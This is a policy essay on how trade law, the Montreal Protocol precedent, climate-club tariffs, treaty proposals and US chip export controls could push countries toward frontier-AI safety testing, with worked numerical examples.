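The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its national-treatment rule, Article III, forbids a country to tax imports more heavily than similar domestic products, or to regulate them less favorably. Article I requires it to treat similar products from all WTO members alike. The EU's deduction for free allowances is partly an attempt to comply with Article III, since without it European steelmakers would get free allowances while importers had to pay. CBAM is harder to reconcile with Article I, because two identical steel coils can face different charges depending on the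 carbon prices in their countries of origin. Magnaghi, in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals*, tests CBAM and similar American bills against these obligations and against the principle in climate law that countries' duties should reflect their different responsibilities and means.

A measure that breaks these rules can still be lawful under Article XX, which has exceptions for protecting human life or health and for conserving natural resources, as long as the country does not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises protectionism. The best-known case concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against the United States, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same program as its own. The Appellate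 Body approved the revised version in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept programs of comparable effectiveness. Country A should therefore accept foreign tests that work as well as its own, even if officials in B run them differently.

A model that customers use over a network is probably a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under the GATS, national treatment applies only to the sectors a country has listed in its commitments, subject to any limits written there. A's lawyers would have to start with A's own list, where "computer services" would probably be the relevant entry. The GATS has exceptions for life and health and for public morals and public order, but none for natural resources. Both treaties also have security exceptions, though a commercial charge would be hard to present as a security measure.

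Antigua's challenge to the United States' ban on online gambling shows how strict the exceptions are. In 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that the ban protected public morals. But American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike. An AI charge that exempted A's start-ups but not B's would have the same weakness. A would also have to check whether WTO members' temporary promise not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, first made in 1998, is still in force. A tax that domestic sellers also pay is easier to defend than a duty on foreign ones.

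Trade law clearly lets a country apply its domestic taxes to imports. It is much less clear whether a country can charge importers for what domestic companies spend on complying with a regulation, such as the $1bn A's firm spends on tests. Lawyers have a similar argument about CBAM, because an emissions allowance is not an ordinary tax. A could avoid the problem by running the tests itself and recovering the money through the 4% charge described earlier, which applies to all frontier AI sales, domestic and foreign. It could then require every model to pass before being sold in A, without needing a separate border charge.

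## Trade limits on countries outside an agreement: the Montreal Protocol

A border charge equalizes the costs of foreign and domestic AI in A's market, but B can pay it and keep racing. To change B's choice, A needs other countries to help make racing expensive. The best-known treaty that works this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with all non-parties (countries that had not joined).

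The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. A tonne does the same damage wherever it escapes. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would therefore also protect countries that kept using them, and might lose its factories to those countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) that American industry used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987 and insisted that no acceptable substitutes existed.

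### What Article 4 forbids

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits are in Article 4. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat, publishes the original wording in *Article 4*.

| Trade with non-parties | The 1987 text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty taking effect | Ban began in January 1990 |
| Exporting the chemicals | Ban from 1993, for developing-country members only | Members extended it to everyone |
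| Importing products that contain them | Ban once members agree on a list | List took effect in May 1992 |
| Importing products made with them | Ban or restrict, if feasible | Members dropped the idea in 1993 |
| Exporting the technology to make or use them | Discourage it and give no new subsidies | Still in the treaty |

The list included refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and fire extinguishers. Products made with CFCs but not containing them were harder to ban. A factory might clean circuit boards with CFCs, but the finished computer would contain no trace that a customs officer could find. Experts advised the members in 1993 that detecting such products would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer would justify.

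Article 4 also has an exemption that an AI treaty could copy. A non-member can keep trading with members if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the required cuts and with Article 4 itself, and it has submitted data to show this. The treaty therefore penalizes what a country does, whether or not it has signed. Complying with Article 4 also means refusing to trade with other non-members, so they can't use the exempt country to trade with members indirectly.

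Members later added chemicals to the treaty through amendments, which each country can choose whether to ratify. The current text, also published by UNEP, therefore defines a non-party separately for each substance. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment. The other 91 counted as non-parties for the chemicals that amendment added. An AI treaty would need a similar clause because its tests would soon be out of date. A country that accepted the first set of tests but not the second would lose access only for the models that the second set covers.

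The treaty also discouraged exports to non-parties through its formula for consumption, which it limits along with production. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-parties could no longer be subtracted. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 would normally have a consumption of 80. If 10 of the exported tonnes went to non-parties, its consumption would be counted as 90, which might exceed its limit. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

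### The threshold, the grace period and the fund

Article 16 of the *Montreal Protocol* required at least 11 ratifications before the treaty could take effect, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of having to cut CFCs almost alone.

A threshold reassures countries that are willing to act but puts little pressure on the others. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had a threshold, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that the treaty did little to change what countries did. After the United States decided not to ratify, Canada and Japan would join only on easier terms. In 2005 Canada's emissions were still about 30% above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make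 a larger cut in the next period, but it could bargain for an easier target in that period or miss the target again.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to make their cuts if they used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person. This made it easier for them to join, but a new member might do very little at first. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main chemicals fell by 88% in the European Union, while it nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. The economic analysis *Who will win the ozone game?* calls the grace period a cause of instability in the agreement. The grace period did not break up the treaty, but it harmed developing countries, some of which complained in 1997 that they had become a market for obsolete refrigerators.

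Rich members also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra compliance costs through what became the Multilateral Fund. They set aside $160m for the first three years and another $80m to be added when India and China joined. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27bn, according to Barrett. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves projects, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority in each group, so the donors cannot decide alone.

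### When joining becomes the better choice

A ban on trade with outsiders puts more pressure on them to join as membership grows. In an invented example with identical countries, a country that stays out of the treaty saves the 3 units it would cost to replace its chemicals, but loses 0.2 units of trade for every member. At 15 members the loss equals the saving, so a country gains by joining once there are more than 15.

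| Members | Trade an outsider loses | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 30 | 6.0 | −3.0 |

Economists call this tipping. With five members, the five would like to leave and no other country wants to join, but with 20, every country wants to be in. Both the fund and the threshold help the treaty get past 15 members, which is the hard part. If a fund pays each new member 1, staying out saves only 2 and the tipping point falls to 10 members. If there is no fund but the treaty takes effect only after 17 ratifications, no country is bound while membership is too small. Each of the 17 then has 16 fellow members, so leaving would cost it 3.2 in trade and save it 3.

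A trade ban can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Why countries joined

Barrett considers the trade limits the main incentive to join and comply. In his account, the threat was enough, and members never had to carry it out. They would have had good reason to do so, because refusing to trade with outsiders would also have stopped production from moving to those countries. He compares this with a dispute over tariffs the United States put on imported steel in 2002. After the WTO ruled against them, the EU prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the American tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start.

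South Korea is the best evidence that the trade limits worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the country's CFCs in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching away from CFCs to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5bn of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that might soon refuse them, and it joined in 1992. Much of that threat came from the possible ban on products made with CFCs, which the members found unworkable and abandoned in 1993, only after Korea had joined.

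The OECD study gives the trade limits less weight. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members agreed to create the fund in 1990, even though the trade limits had been in the text since 1987. India and China said they would join only if they got enough money. The study concludes that the causes can't be fully separated, but that the fund brought in India and China, after which the trade limits made joining worthwhile for nearly every other country. This fits the invented example, where money matters most before the tipping point and trade matters most after it.

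Neither explains why the United States wanted a treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States cut its own CFCs and no other country did, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. The estimated cost was $21 billion in either case. On those figures, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain from cutting its own use whatever other countries did.

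Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Many users found they needed no replacement chemical. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production to avoid cleaning circuit boards and saved more than $300,000 a year. These savings help to explain why members could speed up the cuts, from a 50% reduction in CFCs by 1998 to a nearly complete phase-out by the end of 1995 in rich countries.

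*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022), a later statistical study, found that countries ratified the treaty's amendments faster when they liberalized trade. This is consistent with Barrett's view, though countries that open their markets may be more cooperative in general.

The trade limits therefore probably did little to get the treaty started, but they helped a lot in persuading the remaining countries to join. They worked best on a country like Korea, which depended on exports and was too small to retaliate.

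### Nordhaus's tariff on everything

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade only in the chemicals and products that it regulates. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a broader penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Club members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, and would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making them caused emissions. Nordhaus found that a charge on the carbon in imports, like the EU's, would persuade few countries to join, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export, such as electricity. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

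Nordhaus tested the idea in a 15-region model of the world economy. He tried tariffs from 0% to 10% at four carbon prices and looked for groups that no region or set of regions would want to leave or join.

| Carbon price per ton | How the club did |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Achieved all the possible gains with tariffs of 3% or more |
| $50 | Achieved nearly all of them with tariffs of 5% or more |
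| $100 | Achieved very little except at the highest tariffs, and some regions stayed out even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. His figures for the United States show why. If the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined, then without a tariff the United States gains $7.0bn a year by staying out and loses $1.2bn by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6bn by staying out and gains $35.5bn by joining.

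But most of the gain from joining comes from the tariffs that the United States would put on the remaining outsiders. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. If they did retaliate, the advantage of joining could shrink or disappear. Barrett likewise warns that severe penalties in climate treaties are less believable and could start a trade war.

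With middling tariffs, a club that demanded a carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that demanded $50, because too few countries joined for the tariffs to do outsiders much harm. An AI treaty that required three months of testing might likewise restrain more AI development than one that required a complete halt, unless members of the stricter treaty could threaten much larger penalties.

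### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues, contains the AI proposal closest to the Montreal Protocol. It calls for an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that have adopted them in law and can enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. This should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors will steal secrets. A small country could ask the organization to monitor its companies instead.

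The standards might, for example, require a certified country to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. A country might have to write these bans into law to keep its own certificate.

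That last condition addresses a common problem with sanctions, where each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Under this proposal, a country that stopped enforcing the bans would lose access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues point to the same technique in shipping rules, but they admit that it makes the agreement harder to start. The agreement could also collapse if a large market left, because the remaining countries would have less to lose from being excluded.

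The import ban repeats the part of the Montreal Protocol that failed. A certified country can tell whether a company sells subscriptions to an uncertified model, but not easily whether an engineer used that model to design a car. A legislature that adopted this proposal should limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, at least until there is a practical way to trace products made using one.

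The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, and think military agreements would take longer. The exemption makes it easier for governments to join, but it would also let B be fully certified while its army raced to develop AI.

### A draft treaty that denies outsiders chips

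The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop development until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training above 10^22, and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in monitored facilities.

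Article I of the draft denies non-parties AI chips and the means to make them. This is stricter than the Montreal Protocol, which exempts non-parties that comply with its rules, because only members may own or run the chips that the draft supervises. In a post defending the draft, MIRI adds a ban on importing AI services from non-parties. Countries that join would get access to the coalition's computers for safe uses, and poorer ones would get technical help and have some of their costs covered.

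If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralize its own large computing clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterward. The Montreal Protocol has no comparable measures. Scher and colleagues justify these measures by their belief that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

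They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that under an agreement between the two countries alone, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft's trade limits are therefore a way to hold back everyone else once the United States and China have agreed.

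### How far the ozone analogy holds

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers and relying on a traded input, in this case chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies dominate the production of memory for the chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, no other country could realistically make its own AI chips. Korea, by comparison, was close to self-sufficient in CFCs after a few years. A ban on chip exports could therefore hurt a country outside the agreement more than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did, but China is trying to copy every step of the supply chain. The United States could also attach safety conditions to its chips without waiting for a treaty.

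Whether AI companies could sell a substitute for a forbidden product depends on what the treaty forbids. If it requires tests, tested models can replace untested ones, much as new refrigerants replaced CFCs, and the companies best at testing could profit from the change, as DuPont could expect to under the Montreal Protocol. If it forbids superintelligence, a company whose investors are paying for superintelligence would lose its main project and have nothing comparable to sell instead.

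The military value of AI is a bigger problem. Armed forces used some ozone-destroying chemicals to put out fires, but no country could dominate another by keeping them. In the running example, B's firm sells $8bn of AI a year in A. Suppose it also sells $5bn in third countries and the rest in B. If every other country banned its products, it would lose $13bn of sales and, at 20 cents per dollar, $2.6bn of profit. That loss would be enough to make B accept $1bn of yearly tests if nothing else were at stake, but it would hardly persuade a government that expected a decisive military advantage.

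A tariff like Nordhaus's could raise the penalty. If B exported $400bn of other goods to the members each year, a 3% tariff would come to $12bn a year, though customers in the member countries would pay part of it. But B is large enough to retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China responded by raising its own tariffs and limiting exports of rare-earth minerals, which many industries need.

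In AI, the most likely outsider is the second-largest power. The ozone treaty's founders did not face an outsider of that size. In 1986 the United States and the European Community, which were allies, accounted for about 62% of the consumption in the 20 countries and blocs that the OECD study lists, while China accounted for 4% and India for 0.2%. Trade limits have failed to move a power of that rank before. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) points out that the Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restricts trade with non-parties. The United States has never ratified it, and trades waste under separate agreements that the convention allows.

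The participation threshold would also have to be measured differently. If the treaty copied the ozone treaty and took effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI spending had ratified it, it could take effect without B. A's own customers account for $50bn of the $100bn, and third countries could make up the other $17bn. A would then be bound while its only close rival was free. The treaty should instead require ratification by every country that has a developer within, say, a year of the frontier. B could then block the treaty and demand concessions for ratifying, but A would not have to restrain its firm until B did.

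Trade limits could still work on the third countries, many of which are in Korea's position. If A and its allies offered them money and access to chips, and threatened to exclude their AI products, most would have good reason to join. If they did, B's firm could no longer move its laboratory to a country without rules, or rent computing power there. A would still need to bargain directly with B.

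## Making access to American AI chips depend on safety standards

Most countries that want to train or run AI at large scale need chips from American companies. The US government could, without a treaty, allow those sales only to countries that make their developers test dangerous models. In the running example, A's firm could avoid $1bn a year in testing costs and a three-month wait by building its next laboratory in country C, which doesn't require tests. If C could not buy advanced chips until it required comparable tests, the firm would gain nothing by moving.

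### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them. American officials can still control their sale through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. For advanced AI chips, the rule covers every destination, and new regulations in November 2026 kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

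This leverage is mainly over countries that are still building AI data centers. In early 2025, more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and its closest partners combined, according to figures in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

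In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set terms for chip buyers worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | UK, Japan, Taiwan | No limit |
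| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore | The equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027 |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

A middle country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies there could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, which didn't count toward the cap. A company that met strict security requirements could install about 320,000 by the end of 2027.

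Trusted operators from the United States and its close partners could also build in countries in the middle group, but could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% would likely be hundreds of thousands of chips. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

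To get approval, an operator had to meet 19 conditions that BIS set out in an annex. Outside auditors had to certify its cybersecurity every year. It had to vet its staff, count its chips twice a year and stop relying on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. Its server rooms could not have windows. It also had to restrict any online connection through which someone could extract a model's parameters within six months.

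A few conditions went beyond theft and smuggling. They barred operators from helping governments with censorship or unlawful surveillance, and required them to get permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries. But none of the 19 conditions required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. An approved data center in Germany could have met them all while a customer used it to train an untested model and publish its parameters, because the annex exempted intentional publication.

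Companies never had to comply with most of this. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out a year later in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

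### What replaced it

The Trump administration first negotiated individual deals. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes two from May 2025. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is about ten times as many chips each year as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The agreement with Saudi Arabia involves more than $80bn of investment between companies. Two months later, the governments were still working out the security measures.

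In March 2026 officials again considered a general rule. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft would have let foreign countries import 200,000 chips or more only if they invested in American data centers or gave security guarantees. For up to 100,000 chips, foreign companies would have needed assurances from their governments, according to Freifeld, also of Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13.

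Three days later the department invited companies to form groups and propose export packages under the American AI Exports Program. The packages are "full-stack", meaning they combine chips with the other technology a customer needs to use AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the program as a way to spread American technology and security standards, but does not mention tests of models.

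The regulations of November 2026, the main successor in force, require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of smuggling, though many sales to American companies there are exempt. They also require a license for chips going into any data center, in any country, that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 2027 to get a license.

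### Security conditions and safety conditions

Nearly all of these are security conditions, which keep chips and model parameters away from thieves, smugglers and hostile armies. A safety condition would instead require developers to test their models and fix the problems they find. Meeting one kind of condition does not ensure that the other is met. A well-guarded data center, for example, can run a model that nobody has tested.

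No published American chip rule in force seems to impose a safety condition on foreign buyers. BIS (2026) said the November regulations were meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. The government does not normally publish export licenses, so an individual license could still contain a safety condition.

Washington would also be asking foreigners for something it does not require at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that Executive Order 14409 created a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities but kept to a voluntary approach.

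The Diffusion Rule's method is still useful to legislators. Its 19 conditions bound data center operators directly, and an operator that broke them could lose its approval worldwide. A twentieth condition could forbid operators to rent out computing power for a very large training run unless the developer agreed to test the model before release and share the results. This would work even in a country with no AI law, but the operator would have to know what its customers were training.

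### Section 4 of the moratorium bill

The data center moratorium bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate contains a real safety condition. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those it wants Congress to pass. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), promises that this would "stop a global race". The bill describes three kinds of law:

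- The government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers must benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the wealth.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and local communities must be able to reject them.

The announcement mentions safe AI and protection for workers and the environment, but not subsidies or a local veto. A foreign government could therefore do everything in the announcement and still fail the bill's test.

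The bill orders the Secretary of Commerce to impose the ban, so the Secretary would have to decide which countries pass. It provides no criteria, deadline or appeal, and does not specify whether a country needs all of the listed laws or only most. The Secretary could therefore find nearly every country comparable, or none, depending on whether they disliked the ban or applied it strictly.

The ban covers anyone in a country that fails, so an American cloud company could not equip its own data center there. But it applies only to hardware, so a developer in that country could still rent chips in a country that passed, or in an existing American data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The November regulations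 narrowed that position, but the new license requirement covers data centers serving companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China.

The export ban would take effect on the day the bill became law, even though Congress has not passed the laws that other countries would have to match. This is because the ban refers to the laws as the bill describes them. Other countries would immediately have to meet a standard that the United States itself did not meet. The ban also has no end date. Congress could end the construction moratorium by passing the required laws, but the export ban would continue for every country that had not matched them.

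Existing controls already deny China the best American chips, so much of the new burden would fall on allies. They could not buy American chips for new data centers, and American companies could not build new data centers at home. China makes some AI chips of its own and could keep building. This is a serious flaw in a bill that its sponsors present as a way to stop a race.

### Whether the EU or China would pass

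The EU would probably not qualify under a strict reading of the bill. Its AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models but not to get the Commission's approval before releasing them. European governments also help pay for large AI data centers, which the laws on the bill's list would forbid. A lenient Secretary could give the EU credit for its labor and environmental laws and overlook the rest.

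China comes closer on the first item, because its government reviews models before release. It would have trouble with the others. The bill calls for reviews that protect privacy and civil rights, but China's reviews also cover political content, and China does not allow independent trade unions. Even if China met all the conditions, the separate controls on chips for China would remain.

A test that rates China above the EU on product approval gives credit for having a review, whatever its purpose. To avoid this, a drafter should list specific duties and leave out subsidies and union jobs, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The sponsors may well care as much about workers as about catastrophe, but each extra requirement reduces the number of countries that could pass.

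### A comparability test that officials could apply

Suppose country A designs nearly all advanced chips and wants other countries to adopt rules like its own. It could score each country on six duties.

| Duty in the other country's law | Points |
|---|---|
| Developers test for dangerous abilities before release | 20 |
| An independent body checks those tests | 20 |
| Officials can block or withdraw a model | 20 |
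| Developers protect model parameters from theft | 20 |
| Developers report serious incidents | 10 |
| Data centers keep records of very large training runs | 10 |

The independent check has its own row because it is a stricter version of the testing duty. With these weights, the EU would score about 70, losing points because it doesn't require routine independent checks or make data centers keep records. The United States might score 10 because California requires incident reports. China would earn points for its reviews only to the extent that they covered dangerous abilities.

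A's statute could then read roughly as follows:

1. Officials count a duty only once A's own developers must meet it, and they score countries as a percentage of the points then available.
2. A country earns points for a law in force, with an authority that has the staff and powers to enforce it. Different methods earn equal points if they work equally well.
3. A's testing office publishes a score, with reasons, within 120 days of a country's application. The export-control agency must use that score.
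4. Each country has a full yearly allowance of chips and receives the same percentage of it as its score. A country without testing or protection against theft gets only small orders.
5. The office reviews each score every two years, or sooner if the law changes. A lower score takes effect after six months, except in cases of smuggling.
6. A country or an exporter can appeal to three independent experts, who must decide within 90 days and can send the score back for correction.

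The first clause supplies the standard of comparison that the moratorium bill lacks. Under this clause, the United States could demand very little today, which gives supporters of the test a reason to pass a domestic law first. The second clause follows the WTO's shrimp ruling, under which a country should accept foreign programs that are as effective as its own. It also keeps a government from getting credit for a law that nobody enforces.

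Letting the testing office set the score keeps it out of trade negotiations. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that officials who bargain country by country might trade advanced chips for concessions such as larger purchases of American soybeans. It also doubted that the State and Commerce departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals, since a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 took months. A published score requires less negotiation, and the EU's 27 members could share one.

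Partial credit gives a country a reason to improve even if it can't earn a full score. Suppose C's full allowance is 200,000 chips a year and its score is 70%, so it can buy 140,000. If it added an independent check on developers' tests, it could buy another 40,000. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in CSIS's figures, those chips would cost $1bn. If A demanded a score of 80% and gave no partial credit, C couldn't buy any chips until it reached that score.

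A's chip companies lose $1.5bn of yearly sales to C with partial credit and $5bn under the pass mark. Both losses exceed the $1bn that A's tests cost its AI developer, so a badly designed chip condition could handicap A more than the safety rule it is meant to protect. The losses would be much smaller while chips were scarce, because the companies could sell the chips to other buyers.

The allowance should depend on something like the size of a country's economy rather than on how many chips it requests. Otherwise C could ask for 286,000 chips to get 200,000. A would also have to update the allowance regularly as chips become more powerful. CSIS calculated that the Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s.

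A cannot take back chips it has already sold, so a lower score affects only later shipments. That is still a considerable threat. CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, after four years without new chips, C's newest would be less than a quarter as powerful as the latest ones.

### Buyers who resent the test or turn to Chinese suppliers

If A's conditions annoy its customers enough, they may buy from B instead, and A would lose the sales and the leverage. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. The chip shortage at Chinese AI companies in late 2026 suggests that China still has few good chips to spare, though Beijing could send some abroad for diplomatic reasons. The risk of losing customers is growing, since China is putting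 close to $100bn into its chip industry through one state fund alone, according to Egan.

Buyers also have choices besides American and Chinese hardware. CSIS thought middle countries might jointly develop a less advanced set of AI technologies, good enough for most purposes and free of Washington's control. They could also rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Conditions on chip access give the United States little leverage over a country that downloads a finished model and runs it on chips it already owns. They give it the most leverage over countries that want to train frontier models or host developers who do.

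There is good evidence that the Diffusion Rule caused resentment. India and Israel complained about their place in it, and the middle group even included Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO allies. Malaysia stood to lose business. Forecasters expected its data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia more than any other country.

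Much of this anger was about how the rule ranked countries. Carnegie noted that the rule included no explicit way for a country in the middle group to join the favored one, and recommended adding one. A published score would give Malaysia, Poland and Japan the same list of requirements. A government that objects to American conditions in principle would still be dissatisfied, but it would find it harder to complain of discrimination if American developers had to meet the same duties.

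The United States most needs to avoid offending the countries that help it control the supply chain. Carnegie warned that if Washington restricted chip sales to its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on limits on chip-making equipment for China, or lift existing ones. Chinese chipmakers could then catch up quickly, and buyers who disliked the American conditions could buy from them instead. Washington should therefore agree on the list of duties with those two governments before it applies the test to anyone.

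## Combining domestic limits with export controls on a rival

Conditions on chip exports give a country like C a reason to adopt safety tests, but B's government may refuse any rule that slows its own developer. In that case, A can deny B advanced chips regardless of B's laws, while also limiting its own developer. If both developers slow down, A need not lose its lead because of its safety rule.

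Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this combination. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that in a close race, companies release models without proper testing and governments avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

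In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained how developers could use a lead. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers used that time to work on making models behave as intended. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from controls on them, but readers can check its argument about time with arithmetic.

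### How much time a lead buys

A's firm is six months ahead. If A's firm stops developing new models and B's firm continues as before, B's firm catches up in six months. If export controls cut B's firm to 75% of its previous speed, it needs 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 months to catch up. The controls therefore let A's firm halt completely for only two more months before it loses its lead.

They add much more to a slowdown. Suppose A's firm works at half speed. Without controls, B's firm gains half a month on it every month and catches up after 12 months. With controls, B's firm gains only a quarter of a month every month and needs 24. If full speed is 1, the number of months until B catches up is

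6 / (B's speed − A's speed).

If B is no faster than A, it never catches up.

A also needs to know how much extra time it gets for safety work. If A's firm moves at half speed for 24 months, it ends up 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been, so A gains 12 months before the firm's models become dangerous.

| A's speed | B catches up, no controls | Extra time for A | B catches up, controls | Extra time for A |
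|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Two-thirds speed | 18 months | 6 months | 72 months | 24 months |

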